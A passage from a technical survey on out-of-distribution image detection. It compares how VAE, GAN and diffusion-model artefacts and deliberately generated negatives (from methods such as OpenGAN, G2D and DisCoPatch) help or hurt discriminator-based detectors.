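
A VAE has the same weakness. Viviers and colleagues scored images by how badly a plain VAE reconstructed them, plus a term for how unusual their latent codes were. At the highest severity, AUROC was 97.9% for noise but 10.2% for blur and 0.0% for low contrast, presumably because smooth images are easy to reconstruct. So a VAE detects blur poorly, even though its blurred reconstructions can be useful as negatives.

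Reconstructing images with a diffusion model worked better on blur. This method adds a little noise to an image, uses the model to remove it, and measures the difference between the result and the original. It scored 99.6% on strong noise and 95.1% on strong blur, but 45.0% on low contrast.

### Fine detail can carry content too

In *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models*, Cai and Li (2022) take nearly the opposite view of high frequencies. They argue that generative models give too much weight to backgrounds, and that the high-frequency part of an image contains the outlines of objects, and so its meaning. They use x_H to find unknown content, while Viviers and colleagues use it to find capture faults.

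Their method, frequency-regularized learning (FRL), makes the image grey, subtracts a blurred copy, and gives the result to the generative model as an extra channel next to the colours. The model must then learn the outlines along with everything else. The OOD score is

$$S(x) = -\log p(x, x_H) - L(x)$$

where L(x) is the length of the image when compressed as a PNG file. Plain images compress well, so subtracting L offsets their unfairly high likelihood.

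The offset greatly improves detection on house numbers (SVHN) and handwritten digits (MNIST). With GLOW trained on CIFAR-10, plain likelihood has an AUROC of 7.0% on SVHN and 0.1% on MNIST. The PNG correction alone raises these to 88.3% and 85.8%, and adding the frequency channel raises them to 91.5% and 96.1%. Both additions make detection worse on LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, where AUROC falls from 89.0% with plain likelihood to 21.3% with the PNG correction and 11.4% with the frequency channel added.

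These results don't show that outlines caused the gain. One of the OOD sets is pure noise, which has no objects, yet with a VAE the full method scores 92.2% on it, against 16.7% for the PNG correction alone. At least some of the gain must come from the amount or kind of fine detail. House numbers and digits also differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in much more than their outlines.

Still, the two views are compatible. In the row of six pixels, x_H alone shows where the edge is, and in a whole photograph a set of such edges can show content, such as the outline of a cat. But x_L already shows roughly where the edge is, so x_H mainly adds how sharp the edge is and how much noise surrounds it. If the original row had been the blurred one, x_H would have been 0, −0.0625, −0.0625, 0.0625, 0.0625, 0, with the edge in the same place but weaker and wider. Cai and Li model the image and its fine part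 together, so their model includes information about outlines. CovariateFlow models the fine part given the coarse part, which removes much of that information and leaves mostly sharpness and noise.

The choice affects performance. On CIFAR10-C, Viviers and colleagues found that a VAE trained with FRL had an average AUROC of 57.2%, far below CovariateFlow's 74.9%. The discriminators in this field receive whole images or patches, so nothing separates fine detail from content in their input. A discriminator that has learned to use fine detail may therefore pick up some content as well, which is one possible reason DisCoPatch detects unknown classes.

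### Flaws in VAE and GAN images

A discriminator can use any difference between the real images and the negatives, so we need to know what generators get wrong besides blur.

VAEs lose detail and can also distort it. In *HFI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) passed real photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, a VAE that compresses images so that the diffusion model can work on small codes. The copies had visible errors in eyes, a ring and patterned cloth. *HFI* attributes these errors to aliasing, in which sampling a pattern too coarsely turns fine detail into a false, coarser pattern instead of removing it. For example, stripes that repeat every three pixels seem to repeat every six if one looks only at every second pixel.

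To isolate this effect, Choi and colleagues measured how much the copying error falls when they slightly blur the image first. With the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4, this difference separated real from generated images with an average AUROC of 94.6% on a benchmark of eight generators, compared with 89.7% for the copying error alone.

A less obvious flaw appears at the highest frequencies. In *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that power keeps decreasing all the way to the highest frequency in real photographs, but rises again near the end of the spectrum in generated images. They found this rise in images from GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models (which build an image piece by piece), and in reconstructions from several VAEs.

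They trace it to the activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps between a network's layers. A convolution can strengthen or weaken frequencies that are already present but can't create new ones. A nonlinear step can. Squaring a wave shows how:

$$\cos^2(kt) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(2kt)$$

The result contains a wave of twice the frequency, and a stack of such layers can push power to higher and higher frequencies. Removing the activation functions from Stable Diffusion's VAE almost eliminated the upturn, and with random, untrained weights it was much weaker. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network, though the theory leaves out attention, normalisation and upsampling.

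This complicates the argument that reconstructions train a discriminator to reject images with too little detail. A reconstruction may have too little detail over most of the high-frequency range but too much at the highest frequencies. An out-of-focus photograph lacks detail too, but doesn't have this excess. If the excess is easier to detect, the discriminator may learn to rely on it and accept the photograph. DisCoPatch uses a different, smaller VAE, so its reconstructions may not have the same excess.

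GANs have a better-known flaw, which comes from the way they enlarge images. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images (Extended Version)*, show that both common ways of doubling the resolution amount to inserting a zero after every value and then applying a filter to fill the gaps. For a signal x(n) with N values and transform X(k), the stretched signal x′ has 2N values, and the inserted zeros contribute nothing to its transform:

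$$X'(k) = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\,e^{-2\pi i k(2n)/2N} = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

The last sum is X(k), and it repeats when k increases by N. The stretched signal's spectrum therefore contains the old one twice, with the second copy where the high frequencies should be. For example, the signal 1, 1 has the transform 2, 0. Inserting zeros gives 1, 0, 1, 0, whose transform is 2, 0, 2, 0, so a flat grey area becomes stripes.

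The filter that follows is supposed to remove the extra copy. In a transposed convolution, the network learns this filter, and nothing forces it to learn one that removes the copy. Whatever remains shows up in the image as a checkerboard pattern. In the spectra of the face images that Zhang, Karaman and Chang examined, this pattern appeared as bright spots a quarter and three quarters of the way across, which correspond to a repeat every four pixels. Copying each pixel into its new neighbours uses a fixed smoothing filter, which leaves weaker traces. A stronger filter would remove them entirely but blur the image.

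AutoGAN uses these traces to make negatives. It trains a GAN-style generator to copy real photographs, and a classifier learns to tell the originals from the copies. A classifier trained only on horse photographs and their copies was tested on 14 categories of images from CycleGAN, a generator it had never seen. It averaged 94.0% accuracy with the spectrum as input, but only 65.3% with pixels. The choice of photographs also mattered, as training on winter landscapes instead of horses gave 72.4% with the spectrum. So copies can teach a cue that carries over to another generator, but the cue is the grid, which a real photograph from a different camera doesn't usually have.

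Some of these GAN flaws can now be avoided. Shirvani describes an extra loss term that penalises a generator when the spectrum of its images differs from that of real ones. Li and colleagues cite work that largely removed the gap in high-frequency power by changing only the last enlargement step.

### Diffusion models and newer generators

Researchers disagree about whether diffusion images have too much fine detail or too little. *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls raised high frequencies the most representative trace of generated images, and *When Pretty Isn't Useful* cites an earlier finding that diffusion images shift towards high frequencies. But *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2025) describes diffusion images as usually smoother than real ones, and says the gap widens at higher frequencies. *CSFlow*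 (2026) associates the cartoonish look of some generated images with weak middle-to-high frequencies.

The disagreement probably comes from looking at different generators and frequency bands. Li and colleagues plotted several generators and found some above the curve for real images and some below it, with only the upturn at the end in common. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports traces at low and middle frequencies too. Someone making negatives therefore can't tell from the name "diffusion model" alone whether the images will stand in for blur or for noise.

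The broad shape of the spectrum seems to have become more realistic. *CAMME* (2025) compares several generators and finds that the spectra of two diffusion models, ADM and GLIDE, closely resemble those of real photographs, while GAN images have more power at high frequencies. *Harnessing Frequency Spectrum Insights for Image Copyright Protection Against Diffusion Models* (2025) reports cosine similarities above 0.95 between the spectra of diffusion images and those of their training images, except in the high-frequency components. If the comparison uses raw power, a high similarity is easy to get because low frequencies dominate. Using more denoising steps also brings the spectrum closer to the real one. The training method in *CSFlow* cut the spectrum error by 33% to 51% in the middle band, between 1/32 and 1/8 cycles per pixel, but by only 6% at the highest frequency and 1% at the lowest.

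Many current generators still produce periodic patterns, as GANs did, because they run the diffusion process on compressed codes and then enlarge the result with a decoder. Mandelli and colleagues found spectral peaks in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux, DALL·E 3, Midjourney and others, typically from patterns that repeat every 4, 8 or 16 pixels.

Mandelli and colleagues also built a detector with no learned parts, which just averages the strength of the spectrum at the points of such a grid. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms on real images, the version for 8-pixel patterns caught every image from Midjourney and Flux 1.1 Pro and 98.5% of those from DALL·E 3. It caught only 53.6% from SDXL and 30.4% from Starry AI. They used uncompressed images at their original size, and they expect ordinary JPEG compression to defeat this detector easily.

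Real photographs also acquire these peaks when they pass through one of these autoencoders, although the peaks are fainter than in fully generated images. Negatives made by reconstructing images with a large pretrained autoencoder will therefore probably contain a grid. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports that standard inpainting also leaves grid-like traces across the whole picture, even though it is supposed to replace only part of it.

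It is hard to predict whether a particular batch of images will have a grid. *Mi-Ripple* (2026) tested current AI image editors and found that one service produced no grid in 20 out of 20 images at 1280 × 720 pixels but a grid in 6 out of 6 at 1536 × 1024. Another service produced a grid in all 43 of its images. One ordinary photograph also scored high on the study's measure of spectral anomaly, because of JPEG blocks and repeated structures in the scene. Training data can also matter. Xu and colleagues cite a latent diffusion model whose spectral traces were clear when it was trained on faces but could vanish when the training set was broader.

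The gap in overall high-frequency power has probably shrunk, while the grid and the upturn at the end of the spectrum are still common. The shrinkage is a judgement based on separate comparisons, because none of these studies measured the same quantity across all generations of generators.

Someone who trains a detector on generated negatives can quickly check for this by plotting the average radial curves of the real images and the negatives, then looking for isolated bright points in both two-dimensional spectra. If the curves differ over a broad range, the discriminator may learn something about blur or noise from the negatives. If the main difference is a row of peaks, it can separate the training set perfectly without learning anything about a bad lens or a different X-ray machine. Hiding random frequency bands during training might help, since Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in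 *Frequency-Aware Semantic Fusion with Gated Injection for AI-generated Image Detection* that it narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar generators. Removing the peaks from the negatives before training is more direct, but it leaves any other difference in place.

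## Making negatives with a GAN or an unfinished generator

The flaws described so far are unintended, but since 2017 researchers have also made negatives on purpose. Some train a GAN to generate images at the edge of the ID data. Others use images that an ordinary generator produces before it has finished training.

### Aiming a GAN at the edge of the data

To make negatives for their confident classifier, Lee and colleagues train three networks together: the classifier, with class probabilities P(y|x), a generator G and a discriminator D. Their joint loss is

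$$\mathbb{E}_{in}[-\log P(y|x)] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{G}[\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P(y|x))] + \mathbb{E}_{in}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{G}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

where E_in is an average over real images and E_G an average over generated ones. The first term is the usual loss for classifying real images. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares equal probabilities for all classes, U, with the classifier's output on a generated image. With two classes it is 0 for an output of 50/50, 0.51 for 90/10 and 1.61 for 99/1. The last two terms are the ordinary GAN loss, which is high when the discriminator separates real from generated images well.

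Each round of training updates the networks in turn:

1. The discriminator's update raises the two GAN terms, so it gets better at separating real from generated images.
2. The generator's update lowers the KL term and the last GAN term. This favours images that the discriminator rates as real but that leave the classifier undecided.
3. The classifier's update lowers the first two terms, so it labels real images correctly and becomes undecided on the generated ones.

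This two-class example shows why the generator should end up at the edge. The numbers are invented, and the last column is the sum of the KL term and log(1 − D), with β set to 1.

| Position of the sample | D | Class probabilities | KL | Generator's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle of a class | 0.5 | 99/1 | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| Edge of the data | 0.3 | 60/40 | 0.02 | −0.34 |
| Far from the data | 0.01 | 50/50 | 0 | −0.01 |

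The loss is lowest at the edge of the class unless β is below about 0.2. Below that value, it is lowest in the middle of the class, and the generator makes realistic images like any other GAN.

The example also assumes that the classifier is already undecided far from the data, which an ordinary classifier often isn't. Suppose it outputs 99/1 far away and 90/10 at the outer edge. Those two losses become 1.60 and 0.15, and the best remaining place for the generator is the gap between the two classes, where any classifier is undecided. So the generator needs a classifier that is already undecided outside the data, and the classifier needs the generator's images to become so. (Lee and colleagues say that the procedure is guaranteed to converge because it steadily lowers the loss. But the discriminator's update raises the loss, so the argument doesn't hold.)

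In the tests, the detector flagged an image as out-of-distribution if its highest class probability was low. The table gives FPR95 with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The third column uses real SVHN house numbers as negatives instead of generated images.

| OOD images | Ordinary classifier | House numbers as negatives | Joint loss | Joint loss with variety term |
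| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 86.3% | 0.2% | 74.6% | 86.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 86.4% | 90.1% | 65.0% | 55.2% |
| LSUN | 86.0% | 89.5% | 60.9% | 50.9% |

Training on house numbers taught the classifier to reject only house numbers. The GAN's images helped on all three sets, although the detector still accepted most OOD images. The variety term in the last column penalises generated images that are too similar to each other, much like the one Dai and colleagues used. It helped on TinyImageNet and LSUN but removed the gain on SVHN, so more variety didn't always improve coverage.

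Lee and colleagues' claim that the joint loss outperforms real outliers holds for the TinyImageNet and LSUN rows above, but in their experiments with SVHN as the ID data, real outliers did better. With CIFAR-10 photographs as negatives, FPR95 was 0.0% on both TinyImageNet and LSUN, against 1.0% and 1.1% for the joint loss. Varied photographs are evidently good negatives for house numbers, but not the other way around.

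Lee and colleagues also tried negatives from an ordinary GAN, trained beforehand to imitate the ID data. Classifiers trained with these negatives often did better than the ordinary classifier, but not always, and the GAN aimed at the edge of the ID data did better in every comparison. Its advantage is probably real, but all the absolute figures are optimistic. This is because, although the method trains without OOD images, Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each OOD set to choose β, the batch size and the learning rate, and then reported the best test result.

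### Reaching the places that the GAN misses

As described in the section on poor generated images, this GAN's samples covered only part of the data's edge when the classifier had not been prepared in advance. Vernekar and colleagues saw this with a simple data set of points from two opposite parts of a sphere in three dimensions. They attribute it to the loss, which rewards each sample for being somewhere the classifier is uncertain but doesn't require the samples to cover every such place. They expect the problem to be worse with more dimensions.

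*Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (Sricharan and Srivastava, 2018) uses nearly the same loss terms but trains the generator to raise the loss instead of lowering it. The generator therefore learns to produce images that the discriminator identifies as generated and on which the classifier is confident. That confidence is a mistake, and the next classifier update reduces it.

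In Lee and colleagues' method, the generator competes with the discriminator and cooperates with the classifier. Here both relationships are reversed. The generator now scores best on a sample that is far from the data and has class probabilities of 99/1, which was the worst kind of sample under Lee and colleagues' objective. Once the classifier has learned to output 50/50 there, the generator gains nothing from that sample, and training pushes it towards another place where the classifier is still confident.

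KL(U‖P) has no upper limit, so a generator could keep raising it by producing images with increasingly extreme class probabilities. To prevent this, Sricharan and Srivastava train the generator with the reversed version, KL(P‖U), which can't exceed log K for K classes, or about 2.3 for ten. The classifier still uses KL(U‖P) because it gives stronger gradients.

With handwritten letters as the ID data, their generator drew sharp pieces of letters, while Lee and colleagues' generator drew whole ones. The detector did almost as well as one trained directly on the OOD set, Fashion-MNIST, but that set contains small pictures of clothes, which are easy to distinguish from letters. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the method's average AUROC over SVHN, ImageNet and LSUN was about 12 percentage points higher than Lee and colleagues'.

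This method addresses the problem of confident predictions far from the data more directly, because the generator searches for them. But it still finds them a few at a time, and nothing in the loss keeps the samples near the data or makes them resemble images. The method's success on CIFAR-10 suggests that the samples were useful anyway.

Vernekar and colleagues gave up on the GAN and used the VAE described earlier, which takes perpendicular steps away from real images and decodes codes from the edge of each class. To find the perpendicular directions, let h be the encoder and g the decoder. The Jacobian

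$$J(x) = \frac{\partial g(z)}{\partial z}\bigg|_{z=h(x)}$$

has one column for each number in the code, which describes how the image changes when that number changes slightly. They pick a random vector v of length 1 that is perpendicular to all these columns, and add it to the image:

$$\tilde{x} = x + s\,v, \qquad J(x)^{T}v = 0$$

The step size s is a random number between 0.1 and 1. For negatives at the edge of a class, they fit a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ to the codes of each class, then decode random codes that satisfy

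$$(z-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) = r^2$$

where r is large enough for the resulting surface to enclose 95% of the training codes.

The perpendicular steps used to make negatives change an image only slightly. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a step of length 1 changes a typical pixel by 1/28, or about 4% of the range from black to white. Vernekar and colleagues note that these steps mostly alter the background. In MNIST, the background is plain black, so a network could recognise many of these negatives by faint specks left by the processing rather than by what the image shows.

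Some of the results fit this suspicion. The method's FPR95 was very low when the OOD images came from another data set, such as the handwritten letters mentioned earlier. A harder test uses the MNIST digits 0 to 4 as the ID data and 5 to 9 as the OOD data. On this test, the method's FPR95 was 23.0%, slightly worse than the 21.9% of Lee and colleagues' method and the 18.2% from an ordinary classifier's highest class probability. But on the same kind of test with Fashion-MNIST, its FPR95 was 19.7%, compared with 55.8% for Lee and colleagues' method and 73.5% for the ordinary classifier, so the negatives can also help with unknown classes from the same source. It is unclear why they helped with clothes but not with digits.

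### Stopping the generator early

A generator that hasn't finished learning makes flawed images without any special loss. The difficulty is knowing how unfinished it should be.

Pourreza and colleagues argue that images from an untrained generator are poor negatives even though nearly all of them are outliers, because they are too easy to tell from real ones. G2D therefore saves the generator after every epoch, meaning each pass through the training images, and later chooses several of these saved versions. It uses a Wasserstein GAN, a variant whose loss follows image quality more closely than an ordinary GAN's does. The rule for choosing looks at how much the generator's loss falls over the next five epochs:

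- While the loss is falling fast, the images are close to noise.
- When it falls slowly, they should lie near the boundary of the data.
- When it has almost stopped falling, they count as ID.

G2D takes the same number of images from each chosen generator and labels them all as anomalies for its separate classifier. Together, the generators produce both worse and better images, which may cover more of the area around the normal data than images from any single generator. The rule for choosing generators needs no OOD images, but someone still has to decide what counts as slow. Pourreza and colleagues don't report how the results change with that decision.

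On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of objects, G2D reached AUROCs of 95.7%, 95.1% and 93.9% with one, three and five randomly chosen classes as the ID data and at most 150 images per class. ALOCC, an earlier GAN-based detector, reached 94.2%, 93.8% and 92.3%. The gains are small, but G2D is simpler to run because only the final classifier has to process a new image.

*Old is Gold* (Zaheer, Lee and colleagues, 2020) also starts from ALOCC, whose generator is an autoencoder that removes noise from images and whose discriminator learns to tell the originals from the autoencoder's copies. When Zaheer and colleagues trained a network of this kind on surveillance video, its AUROC rose and fell sharply from one epoch to the next. Salehi and colleagues write in their survey that too little training leaves the discriminator with poor features, while too much makes the copies so realistic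 that they confuse it.

*Old is Gold* changes what the discriminator has to distinguish. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train both networks as usual for 20 to 30 epochs, and keep a copy of the autoencoder from the end of the first epoch.
2. Freeze both versions of the autoencoder and train the discriminator for another 75 steps. Real images and copies from the finished autoencoder now carry the label "good". Copies from the old one carry the label "bad", and so do "pseudo-anomalies". To make one of these, average the old autoencoder's copies of two different images and pass the result through the finished autoencoder.
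3. At test time, pass the new image through the finished autoencoder and give the copy to the discriminator.

The discriminator learns to distinguish good copies from bad ones instead of real images from generated ones. The autoencoder should copy an unfamiliar image slightly badly, with flaws like those in the bad training examples.

The video test, UCSD Ped2, shows people on a walkway, with bicycles and vehicles as the anomalies. The extra training raised AUROC from 92.9% to 98.1%. On Caltech-256, AUROC was 98.2%, 97.7% and 98.1% for one, three and five ID classes. These scores were higher than G2D's on tests built the same way. Taking the old autoencoder from any of the first ten epochs gave similar results on Ped2, and so did averaging the weights from all earlier epochs.

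This stability says less about unfinished generators than it seems to. In the loss, the old autoencoder's plain copies have a weight of 0.001 and the pseudo-anomalies have 0.999, so almost all the training on bad copies uses blends of two images that have also gone through the finished autoencoder. (Leaving out the plain copies still lowered AUROC to 95.9%, a surprisingly large effect for such a small weight.)

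When Zaheer and colleagues skipped that last pass through the finished autoencoder and gave the averaged images straight to the discriminator, AUROC fell to 88.5%, worse than without any extra training. A likely reason is that the averaged images then lack the finished autoencoder's traces. The discriminator can learn to identify them by that difference, which doesn't help at test time because every test image has passed through the finished autoencoder. Negatives should therefore go through the same processing as the images the detector will receive.

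Mirzae, Salehi and colleagues (2022), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, use an unfinished diffusion model. They argue that a diffusion model suits early stopping better than a GAN because its training loss is an upper bound, up to a constant, on the KL divergence between the real and generated distributions. If the bound is tight, a model whose loss has partly fallen should produce images fairly close to the real ones. A GAN has no such guarantee, because its two networks keep changing in response to each other. In their measurements, image quality improved steadily as the diffusion model trained but fluctuated for GANs.

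They use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images, to decide when to stop. A lower FID means that the two sets are more alike. Computing it requires no OOD images.

Mirzae and colleagues take a vision transformer pretrained on the large ImageNet-21k collection and fine-tune it to separate the real images from the generated ones. To score a new image, they add up the squared distances between its features and those of the two most similar training images. They don't use the model's real-or-generated output, as a plain discriminator would, so the negatives serve only to improve the features.

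Their main test uses one CIFAR-10 class as the ID data and the other nine as OOD data. In the near-OOD version, the OOD images come from the most similar CIFAR-100 class. The table gives AUROC for different stopping points.

| Negatives | Other CIFAR-10 classes | Nearest CIFAR-100 class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.0% | 65.5% |
| FID above 300 | 96.8% | 82.7% |
| FID 100 to 200 | 97.7% | 87.1% |
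| FID 30 to 50 | 99.1% | 90.0% |
| FID below 20 | 92.6% | 68.2% |

Mirzae and colleagues say that results vary by at most 2% for reasonable FID values. This slightly understates the variation in the near-OOD test, where the score falls by 2.9 points as FID rises from 30–50 to 100–200. More importantly, very poor images, with an FID above 300, gave about 70% of the largest gain in both tests, while images with an FID below 20 gave almost none of it. If it is unclear when to stop training the generator, it is therefore safer to stop early than late. The useful range of FID will probably differ for other data, because FID depends on the images and their number.

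Stopping early also doesn't make every generator useful. Mirzae and colleagues repeated the procedure with images from a basic VAE, several GANs and a normalizing flow. On CIFAR-10, all of them improved on the pretrained network's 91.0%, from 93.8% with the VAE to 99.1% with the diffusion model. On three more specialised data sets, the other generators were often worse than no negatives at all:

| ID data | No negatives | VAE | Best of the GANs and the flow | Diffusion model |
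| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather photographs | 86.5% | 69.6% | 85.3% | 97.0% |
| White blood cells | 83.1% | 75.2% | 85.3% | 91.2% |
| Factory products (MVTec AD) | 82.5% | 68.8% | 80.5% | 86.4% |

Mirzae and colleagues suspect that artefacts and a lack of variety caused the damage. A network can separate artefact-ridden images from real ones without learning anything about content, and fine-tuning it to do so may ruin features that were already good. The VAE's images did reproduce less of the real images' variety than the diffusion model's on all four data sets. But the generators differ in many ways, so the comparison can't separate the two possible causes.

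The VAE's poor results suggest that VAE images make bad negatives for teaching a pretrained network about content. A VAE might still be useful for detecting blur or noise, since these tests mostly concern what an image shows. Even the diffusion model isn't always the best choice. On the factory products, PatchCore, a detector that uses no generated images, reached 99.6%.

### When negatives are really in-distribution

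The drop at low FID values seems to contradict Kliger and Fleishman's formula, which implies that realistic negatives needn't harm an ideal discriminator's ranking. Even with the threshold of 0.5 that G2D uses, an ideal discriminator would make the same decisions regardless of how many negatives are realistic.

What changes is the size of the difference. Let q be the density of the flawed negatives divided by that of the real images. Compare a typical real image, with q = 0, and an outlier with q = 9:

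| Share of realistic negatives | D, real image | D, outlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 0.48 |

An ideal discriminator could still separate 0.50 from 0.48, but a real network learns from a limited number of images, and in the last case only 1% of its negatives contain useful information. It may well fit accidental differences between the two training sets instead. This would explain why Mirzae and colleagues' most realistic negatives produced a detector only slightly better than the one trained without negatives.

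The methods in this section deal with realistic negatives in different ways:

- **Leave them out.** Mirzae and colleagues stop training before the images become too realistic. G2D skips generators whose loss has levelled off.
- **Change their label.** *Old is Gold* moves the finished autoencoder's copies to the "good" side. Pourreza and colleagues suggest something similar, using a finished generator's images as extra ID examples when real ones are scarce.
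- **Discourage them during training.** In Lee and colleagues' loss, the KL term penalises the generator for images that the classifier assigns confidently to a class.

Labelling a finished generator's images as ID is also risky, because they may still contain a grid or other artefacts, which the detector would then learn to accept. This is harmless in *Old is Gold*, where every test image passes through the same autoencoder, but could be a problem when the detector receives images directly.

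Realistic negatives in Lee and colleagues' method might also harm classification, since they train the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on images that look like a known class. Lee and colleagues saw no sign of this. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.4% with the joint loss and 80.1% without it.

### Choosing which discriminator to keep

Using the GAN's own discriminator as the detector requires choosing one checkpoint, or saved version, as well as a good set of negatives. The negatives change throughout training, and the discriminator changes with them.

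In *OpenGAN*, Kong and Ramanan (2021) tried the two obvious checkpoints, the last and the one with the lowest training error, but neither worked. By the end of training, the generator's images may be so realistic that the discriminator can no longer distinguish them from real ones. Training error is also a poor guide, since it is presumably low whenever the generator happens to be making images that are easily recognised as fake.

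OpenGAN uses a validation set of real outliers to choose the checkpoint that best separates those outliers from ID images. OpenGAN-0 uses outliers only for this choice and is otherwise an ordinary GAN. The full OpenGAN also trains on them, using the loss from the section on poor generated images with separate weights for real outliers and generated negatives.

Kong and Ramanan also apply the GAN to features instead of pixels. They train an ordinary classifier on the ID classes and record the output of its second-to-last layer for each image. The generator then produces lists of such features, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from the recorded ones. Features are much easier to imitate than photographs, and the discriminator takes up only about 2 MB.

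A checkpoint chosen with one kind of outlier might fail on another. To test this, they used TinyImageNet as the ID data and four other sets as outliers: CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST and Cityscapes, which contains street scenes. They used one outlier set to choose the checkpoint or to train, then tested on each set in turn. The table shows the average AUROC, computed from their results, over the 12 combinations where the test set differed from the one used for choosing or training.

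| Use of real outliers | Pixels | Features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a classifier, no generated negatives | 51% | 89% |
| Choosing the checkpoint (OpenGAN-0) | 94% | 98% |
| Training along with generated negatives (OpenGAN) | 96% | 98% |

A classifier trained on pixels with one set of outliers was no better than guessing on the others. Using the same outliers only to choose a checkpoint worked far better, perhaps because choosing among a limited number of checkpoints leaves less room for overfitting than adjusting every weight. Some combinations still failed, such as the pixel version with a checkpoint chosen using CIFAR-10, which had an AUROC of only 55% on MNIST. The full OpenGAN used its last checkpoint in this test, so including real outliers in training seems to make careful checkpoint selection less important.

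These outlier sets differ from TinyImageNet in resolution and style as well as content. In a separate test, Kong and Ramanan held out some classes of a single data set as outliers. OpenGAN-0 on features reached 97.3% on CIFAR-10 and 90.7% on TinyImageNet, while the pixel version reached 97.1% and 79.5%. They appear to have chosen the checkpoints on the same validation sets they used to report results, which would make these figures too high.

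A harder task was to find unknown objects, such as pushchairs, in Cityscapes images pixel by pixel. OpenGAN-0 had an AUROC of 70.9% on features and 54.9% on pixels, while using the classifier's highest probability gave 72.1%. A classifier trained on features from real outliers had 86.1%, and the full OpenGAN had 88.5%. OpenGAN-0 was better than the classifier trained on real outliers when there were about ten images containing them, but worse when there were 50. For anyone who can collect a few dozen relevant outliers, it is therefore probably worth training on them as well as using them for selection.

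The other methods also use real outliers. Lee and colleagues tuned their settings on images from every OOD test set, and Vernekar and colleagues used one OOD set to tune theirs. Someone with no outliers can't tune this way. For covariate shift, they could instead blur, darken or add noise to held-out ID images and choose the checkpoint that best separates the altered images from the originals. None of these studies tested that approach, and it would favour checkpoints that detect whichever corruptions the person thought of.

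### The recipes side by side

The data column includes any OOD images that the researchers used for tuning or selection.

| Recipe | Data needed | Knob to tune | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues: GAN aimed at the edge | Labelled ID images, OOD images for tuning | β, the weight of the KL term | Samples cover only part of the edge |
| Sricharan and Srivastava: GAN aimed at confident mistakes | Labelled ID images | β | Samples drift away from anything a camera would produce |
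| Vernekar and colleagues: VAE steps off and around the data | Labelled ID images, one OOD set for tuning | Step size, weight of the reject class | Large images have too many directions to cover |
| Pourreza and colleagues: several unfinished GANs | ID images | How slowly the loss must be falling | The loss misjudges how close the images are |
| Zaheer and colleagues: bad copies from an old autoencoder | ID images | Weights of the good and bad examples | Negatives with different processing teach a shortcut |
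| Mirzae and colleagues: diffusion model stopped early | ID images, a pretrained network | FID at which training stops | Negatives become too realistic |
| Kong and Ramanan: GAN discriminator chosen by validation | Labelled ID images for the feature version, real outliers | Checkpoint | The outliers in use differ from those in validation |

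## Making negatives with a VAE: reconstructions and random samples

In Mirzae and colleagues' tests, negatives from a basic VAE often hurt the detector more than they helped. DisCoPatch also uses a VAE, but its negatives are meant to imitate capture faults such as blur and noise more than unfamiliar content. Its discriminator also starts from random weights, so it has no good pretrained features that the negatives could damage.

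Caetano and colleagues give two reasons to prefer a VAE over a plain GAN. A GAN has no encoder, so it can generate new images but can't reconstruct a given one. AnoGAN, an earlier GAN-based detector, had to search for an input code that reproduced each test image. A GAN may also collapse into generating the same few images, which the discriminator can recognise easily without learning much. Others had already combined VAEs with discriminators, usually to get more realistic images, whereas DisCoPatch uses the images only for training.

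### The training procedure

The version for ImageNet-1K trains as follows:

1. Resize each photograph to 256 × 256 pixels and cut out 64 × 64 patches at random positions. A training batch mixes patches from many photographs. The settings are 48 patches and a batch size of 67, which presumably means 67 photographs and 3,216 patches.
2. Give each real patch x to the encoder, which outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of 1,024 code numbers. Draw a code z from these bell curves and decode it to get the reconstruction x̂.
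3. Draw another code from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and decode it to get a generated sample x̃. This sample has no original.
4. Run the discriminator on the real patches, the reconstructions and the generated samples, each in a separate pass.
5. Adjust the VAE to make its reconstructions closer to the originals, and to make the discriminator rate both kinds of output as more real.
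6. Adjust the discriminator to separate real patches from both kinds of output.
7. After 30 passes through the training images, discard the VAE and keep the discriminator.

The encoder has four convolutional layers. Each one halves the width and height, so a patch ends up as a 4 × 4 grid with 1,024 channels, or features, at each position. Each layer is followed by batch normalisation (explained later in this section) and a leaky ReLU, which lets a small fraction of each negative value through. The decoder reverses these steps. The discriminator has the same layers as the encoder but outputs a single number between 0 and 1.

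The discriminator has 6.2 million parameters and takes up about 25 MB. Training adjusts 69.1 million parameters in total, so about 91% of them serve only to make negatives. Training took about 30 hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU.

A 64 × 64 patch keeps all the fine detail of the resized photograph but shows only a sixteenth of its area. This makes it easier for the discriminator to learn about texture than about whole objects. The resizing in step 1 also changes the fine detail that the discriminator learns from. Anyone using the detector should resize new images with the same software and settings, or it may flag differences in resizing.

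### The losses

Let D(x) be the probability that a patch is real, as in the earlier sections. The discriminator then minimises

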